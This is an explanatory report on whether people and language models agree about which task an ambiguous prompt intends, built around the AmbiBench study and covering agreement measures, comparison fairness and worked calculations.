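# Do people and language models agree on which task an ambiguous prompt intends?

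## Ambiguous tasks and how agreement is measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. People give it a task by writing a prompt, which can contain an instruction, worked examples, or both. A prompt often fits more tasks than its writer had in mind. For example, a prompt might label "The hawk is in the canyon" with an X and "The director is in the museum" with a Y. If X stands for animals and Y for people, "The hiker is in the meadow" should get a Y. If X stands for outdoor places and Y for indoor places, it should get an X. The two examples fit both rules equally well. These sentences come from AmbiBench, a set of test prompts that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave to both people and models in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*.

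| Sentence | Letter in the prompt | Rule about the subject | Rule about the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | X | X | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | none | Y | X |

This is task ambiguity, meaning that the instructions and examples in the prompt are consistent with more than one task. The hiker sentence is a disambiguating item, a test input on which the candidate tasks give different answers, so the response shows which task the person or model adopted. A sentence about another hawk in another canyon wouldn't distinguish the tasks, since both rules give it an X. If most people answer X to the hiker sentence when nothing in the prompt settles which task is intended, location is their default reading. The designated task is the one the experimenter has marked as correct, whether or not the prompt reveals it. An instruction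 is underspecified when it omits a detail that anyone would need to carry it out, as when someone asks for a list "in order" without naming the order.

An ambiguous task is different from an ambiguous input. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nurse who "handed the doctor her phone". The task is clearly to find the person that "her" refers to, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to do it. In the hawk prompt, every sentence is clear and the task is ambiguous. Anyone can see that the hiker is a person and the meadow is outdoors, but not which of those facts the letter depends on. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for experiments on people. People may disagree about a blurred photograph because they see different things in it, or answer a badly worded question differently because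 they disagree about what the experimenter wants. If a test mixes the two, nobody can tell what the disagreement means.

*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models outright was not a reliable way to identify ambiguity, while linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) could detect it, sometimes with over 90% accuracy. This suggests that a model can carry the information that an input has two meanings, but it doesn't show which of two tasks the model would take up.

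In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A feedback-trained model is a base model with further training on human demonstrations or on human ratings of its answers. The distinction matters because a base model is not specifically trained to treat text as a request. Andrew Lampinen, cited on this point in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), observes that the likely continuation of a bare question might be a blank line for someone to fill in, or a joke mocking the question. The methodological guide *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends comparing base and fine-tuned versions of a model because training on human feedback introduces systematic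 biases of its own.

People and models can have a strong default reading of an entire task. Webson and colleagues showed people two pieces of text with an irrelevant remark between them and asked for a Yes or a No. When the remark was a complaint about inflections in English, which asks for nothing, people still mostly answered as if the question were whether the second text followed from the first, a standard exercise called natural language inference. They scored 0.79 on that exercise, and four models available in 2023 scored between 0.67 and 0.83, so people and models shared a default. They differed when the instruction clearly asked for another task. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people judged the meaning and scored 0 on inference, while the models T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1 and two others scored 0.6. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to the human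 pattern, with a lot of variance. The researchers could tell the two tasks apart only because they had hand-picked pairs of texts for which the tasks had opposite answers.

### A test for which rule a learner prefers

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give the general form of such a test, which they used to find out which features of a text models prefer. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples. Take two rules, h1 and h2, each of which assigns a 0 or a 1 to any text. Fill the prompt with examples on which the rules agree, every one of them. Then test on items where they disagree, again every one. Write f(x) for the answer the learner gives to item x. For either rule h:

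h-accuracy = (number of test items with f(x) = h(x)) ÷ (number of test items)

In their illustration, the prompt labels positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could track sentiment or topic. The test items include positive restaurant reviews, which are labeled 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the topic rule. Since there are only two possible labels and the rules disagree on every test item, each answer counts for exactly one rule, and the two accuracies add to 1. A learner that follows sentiment on 900 of 1,200 items has a sentiment accuracy of 0.75 and a topic accuracy of 0.25. An accuracy of 0.5 means no preference. "Accuracy" is a bit unfortunate here, because neither rule is the right one.

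The 0.5 is reliable only if the test set is balanced, with as many items where h1 gives 1 and h2 gives 0 as the other way round. If all the test items were positive restaurant reviews, a model that always answers 1 would appear to be classifying by sentiment. On a balanced set, the same model gets 0.5. Si and colleagues also shuffled the examples in the prompt and corrected for language models' known tendencies to favour the most frequent label and the most recent one.

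The hawk prompt shows why such precautions are needed. An answer of X fits the location rule, but it also fits alternation, since the letters so far are X, then Y. It fits a rule about word length too, because "hiker" (five letters) is closer in length to "hawk" (four) than to "director" (eight). Swapping the order of the examples distinguishes the location rule from alternation. Word length needs a separate control, perhaps an animal with a long name. A disambiguating item separates only the tasks that the experimenter thought of, and Tamkin and colleagues point out that a prompt in ordinary use may be consistent with arbitrarily many tasks.

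An average of 0.5 can also hide preferences. If a model always follows sentiment after one set of examples and always follows topic after another set, its average over the two prompts is 0.5, the same as the expected average from choosing at random.

A person who can't tell whether a sentence is grammatical will give uninformative answers on an item that pits grammar against inference. Webson and colleagues therefore gave each participant four control items after the test item, to check that the participant could do the tasks. Without such controls, a researcher may mistake an inability to apply the location rule for a preference for the subject rule.

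### Three things called agreement

Researchers can compare people's and models' answers to the same items in at least three ways, and papers use the word "agreement" for all of them.

Accuracy on the designated task is the share of items on which a respondent gives the answer the experimenter marked as correct. Most benchmarks use this measure, and it suits tasks whose right answer can be worked out from the prompt. It suits ambiguous prompts less well, because the respondent may have no way to know which task the experimenter designated. If the experimenter picks the task by tossing a coin, respondents who always go by location, always go by subject, or guess will all average 50%. Their different default readings show up only when the scores are broken down by task.

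Matching the majority means scoring responses against the answer most people gave instead of the one the experimenter marked as correct. These two standards can differ considerably. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark defended a discussion of someone's art. Its official label is "unsupportive", but people gave it a mean rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive. These items are not ambiguous prompts like the hawk example, but they show that a designated answer can be a poor stand-in for human judgment if it hasn't been checked against people's answers.

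Measuring agreement by the distance between answer distributions takes minority answers into account. Ying and colleagues object to majority labels because they discard the range of human judgments, and recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. They also distinguish human-level performance, which means matching or exceeding people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors and having a similar spread of answers.

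Which measure to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Language models and psychological sciences* gives the example that around 20% of people believe 400 is more even than 798. A developer building an assistant wants it to avoid that mistake, but a psychologist who wants a model of human thought wants the model to reproduce it.

### One item on which people split 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of people give the location answer to the hiker item, 30% give the subject answer, and a model always gives the location answer. How well does the model agree with people?

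Suppose 70% of people choose location, 30% choose subject, and the model always chooses location. The model then matches the majority every time, and it matches a randomly chosen person with probability 0.7. Two randomly chosen people match if both choose location or both choose subject, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. By this measure, the model agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. If the model instead chose location a share q of the time, its chance of matching a random person would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is largest when q is 1, so a model scores best on this measure by never giving the minority answer.

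The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions of answers differ, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common (when the logarithms have base 2). The recipe is to average the two distributions, work out how far each one lies from that average, and take the mean of the two results. With P for people, Q for the model and M for their average:

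P = (0.7, 0.3), Q = (1, 0), M = (0.85, 0.15)

People to average: 0.7 × log2(0.7 / 0.85) + 0.3 × log2(0.3 / 0.15) = −0.196 + 0.300 = 0.104

Model to average: 1 × log2(1 / 0.85) = 0.234

Divergence: (0.104 + 0.234) / 2 = 0.169, or about 0.17

The quantity in the two middle lines is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Ying and colleagues suggest. The divergence directly from people to this model would be infinite, because the model never gives an answer that 30% of people give. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids this. Comparing numbers across papers requires checking the definition, since some software returns the square root, which here is 0.41.

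Other models could be compared with the same people, and the table lists their scores side by side. Most people chose location, so the column where location is the designated task also shows how often each model matches the majority.

| Model's answers, location / subject | Accuracy if location is designated | Accuracy if subject is designated | Match with a random person | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
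|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 70 / 30 | 70% | 30% | 58% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.03 |
| 30 / 70 | 30% | 70% | 42% | 0.12 |
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0.49 |

The model that splits 30 to 70 has the opposite default reading from people, but it diverges from them less than the model that always sides with the majority, so it would seem the more human of the two if only divergence were reported. Scoring models only on how often they match the majority would favor the model that never gives the minority reading, even over one that reproduces people's answers exactly. Accuracy scores reverse if the experimenter designates the other task as correct.

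A model can have a divergence of 0 from people on each item and still differ from them in how consistently it follows one rule. Ying and colleagues mention The Dress, a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The averaged answers look uncertain, though each viewer is quite sure. Suppose people treat the hiker item the same way, so that 70% have firmly adopted the location rule and 30% the subject rule. Given a second disambiguating item, say a bear in a laboratory, 70% follow location both times and 30% follow subject both times. A model that draws afresh on each item, with the same 70 to 30 odds, follows location twice in 49% of runs, follows subject twice in 9%, and switches rules in the other 42%. Its divergence from people is still 0 on each item alone. A researcher can find the difference only by giving each respondent more than one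 disambiguating item and looking at the answers together.

### What makes a comparison fair

The measures assume that people and models faced the same problem. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which they did not. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

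Some experimenters give people and models almost the same wording. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under imperfect workplace norms, both read the same instructions, and the only difference was that people answered with toggle buttons and models with structured text. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), the one substantial change was that people were asked to answer as quickly as possible, while models were instead given a list of the permitted answers. Tamkin and colleagues added more text for their human participants, because people had quit pilot runs in confusion or frustration. It told them to continue the pattern and warned that the pattern might become clear only over time.

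That sort of help is harmless in most experiments, but when the task is ambiguous, it is part of the evidence about the task. A person who knows there is a pattern to continue knows something that the bare prompt leaves out. Feedback has an even larger effect, because once a participant sees the correct answer to a disambiguating item, the task is no longer ambiguous and later answers measure learning. In a small pilot by Webson and colleagues, participants who had an instruction about paraphrase, but saw answers scored by the inference task, quickly reinterpreted the instruction to fit the answers.

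Repetition can change how people read a task even without feedback. In the same pilot, people judged the grammar of one sentence after another, and every sentence was grammatical. They began to doubt that the task was about grammar, and one decided that grammar might also cover whether the statement was valid given the text. The main experiment therefore gave each person a single test item. The researchers acknowledge that this situation is contrived and resembles neither ordinary learning nor most psychology experiments, where participants usually get some practice first. They conclude that prompts with examples are probably a better way to test what a model can do, though less controlled. A single item is better for measuring default readings, because practice changes them.

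Unlike models, people also get tired. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to run pilots, randomise the order of trials, include attention checks and report who the participants were, including how many there were, which published comparisons sometimes omit. A careless response to a question with a right answer usually shows up as an error, but on a disambiguating item it looks just like a minority reading. Suppose attentive people split 80 to 20 and a third of the sample clicks at random between the two options. The observed share for the majority is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7, rather than 0.8. Attention checks therefore have to use items with an unambiguous answer, as *GAIN* did with dummy scenarios that told workers which option to choose.

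### One answer per person, many runs of one model

Experiments often collect one answer from each of many people and many answers from one model. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes repeating one procedure 100 times to obtain 100 "simulations". *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares 172 people with 566 to 568 "participants" in each language-model group. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt are draws from a single distribution, not answers from a population. With 567 runs, the standard error on a share of 70% falls to about 2 percentage points, but that precision applies only to one model's habits under one wording. Ying and colleagues suggest building a population of simulated individuals who are each self-consistent, so that the spread comes from differences between them rather than from one source contradicting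 itself.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. A model that assigns 70% to location and 30% to subject would then give the location answer every time, and its divergence from people would be 0.17. If its answers were instead sampled in proportion to its probabilities, the divergence would be 0. So the difference between the first two rows of the table could come from the temperature setting alone. H-accuracy has the same weakness. At temperature 0, a model that leans 51 to 49 towards sentiment on every item scores 1.0 for sentiment.

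Studies usually collect too few human answers. *GAIN* collected seven decisions for each of its 1,200 scenarios, which is a lot for this field. Yet if a population splits 70 to 30 between two options, a random group of seven will show the wrong majority about one time in eight. Two such groups could easily split 6 to 1 and 4 to 3, a divergence of 0.07, even though both came from the same population. A model's divergence from people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two samples of people diverge from each other. Ying and colleagues ask for similar numbers of samples from people and models, which at least makes the noise comparable.

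### Pictures as text, and items seen before

Visual puzzles raise a further difficulty because a person usually looks at a picture, while a language model often gets a written version of it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a similar problem in image recognition, where a person sees a photograph sharply at the centre and blurrily at the edges, while a machine may receive all of it at one resolution. Turning a picture into text changes it far more. A square that a person sees at a glance becomes digits scattered over several lines, and a rule about squares may no longer be the natural one to try. People and models could therefore differ in their default readings because of the format alone.

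A text puzzle can include an extra demand that a person might hardly notice. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which strings of letters change according to a rule and the solver must apply the same change to a new string. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was rearranged, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do poorly without a tool. People could look back at the printed alphabet.

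Exposure in training creates the opposite problem, because it can inflate a model's score. Researchers have often tested models with the Sally-Anne story, in which a child looks for an object where she left it, not where someone has since moved it. Ying and colleagues note that such well-known items, along with their answers, are probably in the models' training text. A model that has seen a published ambiguous puzzle and its designated answer can give that answer without having any default reading. The obvious remedy is to write new items, or at least to change the names and surface details of existing ones.

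### Whether conditions should be identical

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and models should be "species-fair", which can mean testing them under different conditions. The idea comes from psychologists who compare infants with adults and animals with people. Experiments on reward, for example, use water or cocaine for rodents, stickers or toys for children and money for adults. Giving rodents money would make the procedures identical but the comparison worthless. In his example from machine vision, people recognise an object from a small patch of an image down to a certain size and then abruptly fail. Neural networks at first seemed to decline gradually, but they were tested on patches chosen to suit people. When Christina Funke and colleagues used patches selected by the networks, the networks showed the same abrupt failure.

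Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that the demands a procedure adds to the ability under study should be equal for people and models, and that an identical procedure may add more for one than the other. They cite work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on grammar. A model often does worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when the researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The explicit question requires an additional skill that isn't being measured.

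Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to this kind of repair. They had reported that three language models judged grammaticality at close to chance and gave unstable answers. Hu and colleagues re-evaluated the models by comparing probabilities within pairs of sentences, and found them in line with human judgments. Leivada and colleagues reply that this replaces the original task, because comparing two sentences gives a relative judgment, while the people had made absolute judgments about single sentences. They argue that the different standard makes the models look better than they are.

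Both sides are partly right about ambiguous tasks, and what must match between people and models is easier to decide than it is for grammar. Anything that bears on which task is intended must be the same for both, including the instruction, the examples and any hint that a pattern exists, because changing it changes what the experiment measures. The way of answering can differ. Comparing a model's probabilities for X and Y after the hiker sentence gives it the same two options as a person typing a letter, so the objection from Leivada and colleagues has less force here. Orienting examples are harder to handle, because a base model may need some before it answers at all, but examples from one of the candidate tasks would suggest that task is the intended one. They would have to come from an unrelated task or be ambiguous themselves.

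Another bias remains even under matched conditions, because people choose the candidate rules. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, use a case study to show how a human reference point can distort the interpretation of results. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* argues for studying a model on its own terms before asking where it resembles people, since a test designed for people may bring out only the mistakes people make. Subject and location are both rules that people think of readily. A model that used word length instead would score close to 0.5 on a test with varied sentences, and the experimenter would record that it had no preference.

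## The same ambiguous sentences given to people and models

The hawk and hiker sentences come from an experiment with 180 people and about a dozen language models. Tamkin and colleagues, who released it in December 2022, tested how well people and models find the designated task when it is stated in the prompt, left out, or revealed gradually through examples. They measured accuracy throughout, but some answers also reveal default readings, and on one feature everyone in the human sample had the same default.

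### Six features in three pairs

Every AmbiBench sentence has two features that a rule could depend on, and each feature has two values. The benchmark uses six features, always in the same three pairs.

| Pair of features | Template | Example | Possible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor) | The [subject] is in the [location] | The worm is in the courtroom | 400 |
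| Leader (religious or secular) and pronoun (he or she) | [He or She] is in the [indoor location] with the [leader] | She is in the hotel lobby with the ayatollah | 400 |
| Noun (proper or common) and verb (negated or affirmative) | [Noun] [verb phrase] in the [indoor location] | Hermione Granger may not be in the museum | 2,000 |

A program fills in the templates from short lists of ten animals, ten occupations, ten indoor and ten outdoor places, ten religious and ten secular leaders, and ten famous names, some of them fictional. The verbs come from five negated phrases, such as "is not" and "could not be", and five matching affirmative ones. The resulting sentences are often silly, and nobody has a practical reason to sort them, but using templates lets the researchers know exactly which of their rules fit a given set of examples. They avoided features such as full stops and capitalisation,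 which people might pick up much more easily than models.

Every prompt opens with an instruction to output X if the sentence contains a certain feature and Y otherwise. The informative version names the feature, for example "a proper noun", while the uninformative version says "[category withheld]" instead. Labelled sentences follow in one of two layouts, with either an arrowhead before each letter, or a Q before each sentence and an A before each letter. Models can be sensitive to such details, so Tamkin and colleagues averaged the results over both layouts. They also randomised the designated feature, which letter went with which of its values, and the order of the examples, so that preferring X or repeating the last letter would not improve a model's score on average.

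### Who took part

The people came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They saw the same text as the models and typed X or Y into a box. Tamkin and colleagues did not use buttons because they wanted to avoid priming people and to keep the conditions similar for people and models. Each person took part only once because people, unlike the models, would carry experience from one prompt to the next.

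The base models were Jurassic-1 Jumbo from AI21 and four models from OpenAI (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). Curie has 6.7 billion parameters (weights), davinci 175 billion and Jumbo 178 billion. The feedback-trained models also came from OpenAI, and the strongest were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. T0++ was instead fine-tuned on a large collection of written task instructions. The conference version of the paper by Tamkin and colleagues adds Flan-T5, which had similar training.

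It isn't entirely clear what kind of feedback training the OpenAI models had. The paper refers to "human feedback data" and highly rated model outputs, while the conference abstract by Tamkin and colleagues calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had also not released the models' sizes. Davinci and text-davinci-002 may differ in size and other training data as well as in feedback, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback training.

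People got one hint that the models lacked. An opening screen warned them that the instructions might deliberately withhold some information and that brackets would mark the place. Without the warning, people could mistake a bracketed phrase for a fault in the survey. The exact placeholder seems to matter little, at least to the two models that Tamkin and colleagues checked. Davinci and text-davinci-002 performed the same when the made-up noun "wug" replaced the bracketed words.

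### Two examples and an instruction

In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences, one X and one Y, followed by a sentence to label. The two labelled sentences differed in both of the paired features. For example, if one was about an animal outdoors, the other was about a person indoors. The last sentence was a disambiguating item because it broke this pairing, like the hiker in the meadow, who is a person outdoors. The labels in the examples fit either feature, so only the instruction could show which one to use.

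The 33 people whose instruction named the feature made no mistakes on five of the six features. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 did almost as well. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the smaller models with feedback training and two large models without it, davinci and Jumbo. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that neither size nor feedback training was enough alone, but that the two together could approach human performance.

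The human lead over the best models is based on only 33 people spread over six features. That makes five or six people per feature, so one wrong answer lowers the score on a feature by 17 to 20 percentage points. Each model answered 720 prompts at each level of instruction, or about 120 per feature. The paper is also a little inconsistent about whether people or models did better. According to its introduction, the largest feedback-trained models matched or outperformed people under every kind of specification, but according to its results section, people did best when the instruction named the feature.

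This half of the experiment tests whether respondents use an instruction to decide between two rules, which is especially useful to know about base models. It doesn't show which rule respondents would choose by default, because the prompt indicates which one is intended.

The uninformative prompts do leave the intended task open. The 51 people who answered them scored about 50%, as did many of the models. (An appendix calls the people's test "unambiguous", apparently a slip for "uninformative".) Jumbo, ada, babbage and curie scored lower because they often produced something other than X or Y, such as Z, so their low scores don't indicate which rule they preferred.

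Because the designated feature was randomised, anyone who answers with a valid letter will average 50%, whatever their default reading. The 50% score therefore doesn't support Tamkin and colleagues' explanation that people and models understood the format and chose between X and Y at random.

### Why people scored 100% on negation

When negation was the designated feature, people scored 100% even though the instruction didn't mention it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, but not models, may have an inductive bias that makes negation especially salient.

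One of the paper's sample prompts shows what such a bias would do. "The student was not in the hotel lobby" is labelled X, "Lebron James is in the theatre" is labelled Y, and the sentence to label is "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house". Someone who goes by negation answers X because the sentence contains "not", while someone who goes by proper nouns answers Y because it contains a name. The experimenters chose the designated feature at random. In this prompt it was the proper noun, so X is wrong, but X would have been correct if they had drawn negation.

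A score of 100% on negation therefore can't be a sign of skill. People answered by negation by default, which was scored as correct when negation was the intended feature and must have been scored as wrong when proper nouns were. The uninformative prompts for the two features look the same to the reader, so about the same share of people should answer by negation in both groups, apart from sampling error. If everyone does, accuracy on proper nouns should be close to 0%. In their discussion, Tamkin and colleagues comment only on the 100%, which on its own could easily be mistaken for an unusual human ability.

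The wording of the instruction could account for a preference in some prompts, but not for a 100% preference across all of them. The instruction says to output X if the sentence "contains a" withheld category. A sentence can contain a negation, but "contains an affirmation" sounds odd. In the Nolan prompt the X goes with the negated sentence, so the wording points towards negation. If the letters are swapped, the X goes with Lebron James, and the same wording points towards proper nouns. Tamkin and colleagues randomised the letters, so the wording doesn't point towards the same task in every prompt.

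Another possible cause is that every negated sentence contains the word "not", while there are ten different names, so a reader comparing the sentences by eye would notice "not" first. Repetition can't be the whole explanation either, because "he" and "she" repeat just as regularly, and Tamkin and colleagues report no comparable result for pronouns. It may matter that "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while changing a pronoun leaves most of it intact, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

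Tamkin and colleagues distributed the prompts roughly evenly, so the 100% comes from only about eight or nine of the 51 people, those who got an uninformative prompt with negation as the designated feature. If eight people guessed at random, all eight would be right with probability 1 in 256. Because this could have happened on any of six features, the chance of at least one perfect score is a little over 2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and most people probably do lean towards negation. The evidence that nearly everyone does is weaker, because if only 70% of people preferred negation, all eight would still choose it about 6% of the time.

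The paper's error bars don't show how uncertain a perfect score from a small group is. They come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the answers already collected. When all those answers are correct, every new sample is too, so the error bar has no width, even for a group of eight people.

Still, the negation result is the best evidence in AmbiBench on whether people and models share a default reading, and it suggests that here they don't. Suppose all people choose negation and a model splits evenly between negation and proper nouns. Both average 50% accuracy over the pair, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers is 0.31, larger than the 0.17 between people who split 70 to 30 and a model that always gives the majority answer.

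### Up to twenty examples with feedback

In the second experiment, people and models had to infer the designated feature from the examples alone. Each of 96 people, 16 per designated feature, labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the correct letter after each answer. The two features now varied independently, so the two possible rules gave different letters for some sentences and the same letter for others. Models received all 20 sentences with their letters in a single query. A model of this type uses only earlier text when it predicts a word, so the researchers could read off its probability for each correct letter as if it had been answering one sentence at a time. They ran 720 such sequences for each model.

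Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people, which surprised the researchers, and text-davinci-003 also did better than people. People did about as well as Jumbo and curie, and OpenAI's other models did worse. T0++ did poorly in the arrow layout because it usually answered with a noun instead of a letter, but it was also near chance in the question-and-answer layout. Flan-T5 also did poorly.

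Size alone did not help consistently. Curie reliably beat davinci, which is about 26 times larger. Feedback training lowered curie's accuracy but greatly raised davinci's. This gives some support to the claim that a model needed both size and feedback training to reach high accuracy. However, davinci also matched text-davinci-002 after fine-tuning on a small set of ambiguous prompts, without any large-scale feedback training.

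Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the weaker models had failed to learn that they should answer X or Y. By the end of the 20 examples, even the smallest models always gave one of the two letters, so their remaining errors were about the rule.

The people tested seem to have made an effort. Most spent between four and eight minutes on the task, didn't appear to guess, and left thoughtful comments. Tamkin and colleagues still caution against calling the best model superhuman, because they tested only one sample of people, who may have got tired or distracted over 20 sentences. People offered a bonus for each correct letter might well have scored higher.

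The two experiments also measure different abilities, so the results do not conflict even though people led in one and trailed in the other. Using a named feature requires understanding one instruction. Finding an unnamed feature requires keeping track of which rules fit all the examples so far, and a model can consult all the earlier sentences each time, while a person may lose patience. Doing the task also does not require being able to describe it, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often failed to name the feature they had been using successfully.

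### The best score any learner could get

Some errors are unavoidable because the early examples don't contain enough information. To show how many, Tamkin and colleagues compare people and models with an ideal learner called a Bayesian oracle. It performs at chance until the examples show which task is intended, then answers perfectly. All the models fell well short of it. The paper describes the oracle in words, and the formulas below are this report's own, derived from the experiment's design.

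Suppose the first labelled sentence is "The hawk is in the canyon", with an X. It fits a rule about animals and a rule about outdoor places, so it can't separate them. The next sentence separates them if it changes one feature and keeps the other, as a hiker in a meadow does. It leaves both rules standing if it keeps both features (a bear in a river) or changes both (a student in a theatre). Each feature takes either value with probability 1/2, so each new example leaves the matter open with probability 1/2. After n examples, where n is at least 1:

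probability that the task is still open = 2^-(n-1)

A learner that guesses while the task is open gets half of those answers right and all the others:

accuracy on the next sentence = 1 - 1/2 × 2^-(n-1) = 1 - 2^-n

A careful learner can do better than this, because it doesn't always need to know the rule. After the hawk sentence, a bear in a river must get an X under either rule, and a student in a theatre must get a Y. Only sentences on which the rules disagree require a guess, and they make up half of the total. While the task is open, this learner is therefore right 3/4 of the time:

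accuracy on the next sentence = 1 - 1/4 × 2^-(n-1) = 1 - 2^-(n+1)

| Labelled examples so far | Task still open | Accuracy if guessing until the task is settled | Accuracy if also using sentences on which the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

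Before the first example, both learners score 50%, since nothing shows which letter goes with what. Over all 20 sentences, the learner that guesses makes 1.5 errors on average, and the more careful one makes 1. The best possible average is therefore 95%, or one mistake per person. The paper's oracle performs at chance until the task is settled, so it isn't quite an upper limit. A respondent could beat it on the early sentences by noticing when the rules agree.

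By the sixth sentence, missing information explains hardly any errors. A person or model that still makes many mistakes has failed to use the examples, perhaps by forgetting them or by testing a rule about something else, such as the length of the words. The calculation assumes that the learner knows there are only two candidate features. People didn't know that, so we should expect them to be slower than the ideal learner even if they reason well.

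The second experiment also contains more information about default readings than its accuracy curves show. In almost every sequence, the two rules first disagree on a particular sentence, typically the second or third. Nothing before that sentence favours either rule, so the answer to it shows which one the respondent preferred. The 96 people gave about 32 such answers for each pair of features, against about 17 in the first experiment. Tamkin and colleagues plot accuracy by position, which mixes these answers with others that don't depend on a preference. Someone with the original responses could check the negation result on nearly twice as many people.

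### A name that changes where files are stored

Tamkin and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on a more practical case than sorting sentences about hawks. An employee wants commands that create "buckets", containers for files, on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt gives two example commands, for Sato Tamotsu and Yuki Hashimoto, and both place the bucket in a region in Japan. The prompt ends with a request for a bucket for someone with a name like Margaret Richards. The examples are consistent both with putting every bucket in that region and with choosing a region to suit the person's name.

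The model followed neither rule consistently. Its choice varied with the national origin of the name, even though the rest of the prompt stayed the same. It chose a different region, typically in the United States or Europe, far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian ones. After one more example showing that the bucket should still go in Japan for a name from one of these groups, the model was nearly perfect on other names from that group. The test does not show whether a Greek example would also have resolved the ambiguity for Indian names.

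In this case the default reading depends on the item as well as the prompt. An average over all the names would show only that the model sometimes stays in Japan, and would hide that the name predicts when it does. The bucket test also shows how task ambiguity can go unnoticed. In practice these commands include many other settings, so an unexpected region is easy to overlook.

No people took this test, so it can't show whether the model departed from a human default. Some people would probably move the bucket for Margaret Richards too. It's reasonable to store files near the person who uses them, but a name is a poor guide to where someone lives. A human comparison would have to check whether people also treat Greek and Indian names differently from White American ones. The two lists of ten names that Tamkin and colleagues used for those groups would be an easy place to start.

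### Newer models

The OpenAI models tested in the study were retired long ago, and there appears to be no rerun of AmbiBench that compares people with models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer experiments use ambiguous examples but don't include human participants.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) has the result closest to the negation one. Its prompts contain examples that map a pair of numbers to one of the two, such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4. The rule could be to take the first number or the even one. When only the even number counted as correct, the model scored 0%. It scored 94% when the second example was [3, 4] → 4, which rules out taking the first number. The researchers describe the 0% as a failure caused by ambiguity, but it looks more like a very strong default to the first number, since the ambiguous prompts also activated the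 parts of the network that they associate with choosing it. The same answers would presumably have scored close to 100% if the first number had counted as correct instead. People might well choose the first number too, but the researchers didn't test them.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that fit several plausible rules with examples that point more clearly to one, using the same test items for both. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters did better with the clearer examples on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. This is what we would expect from the calculation for the ideal learner, because additional examples help only if they distinguish between the rules.

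However, a few clear examples can outweigh many ambiguous ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gave Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the task of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. Some verbs, like "cut", are the same in both tenses, so they also fit a rule to copy the word. The model was still 95% accurate when seven of its ten examples were ambiguous, and most of its errors were copies. The researchers intervened on the network and found that the clear examples carried the information about the task to the point where the model answers, and that the surrounding ambiguous examples had changed how the model represented the clear ones. Past tenses are much more familiar than AmbiBench's arbitrary letters, so the 95% doesn't show that Gemma-2 2B would have beaten davinci on the hawk sentences.

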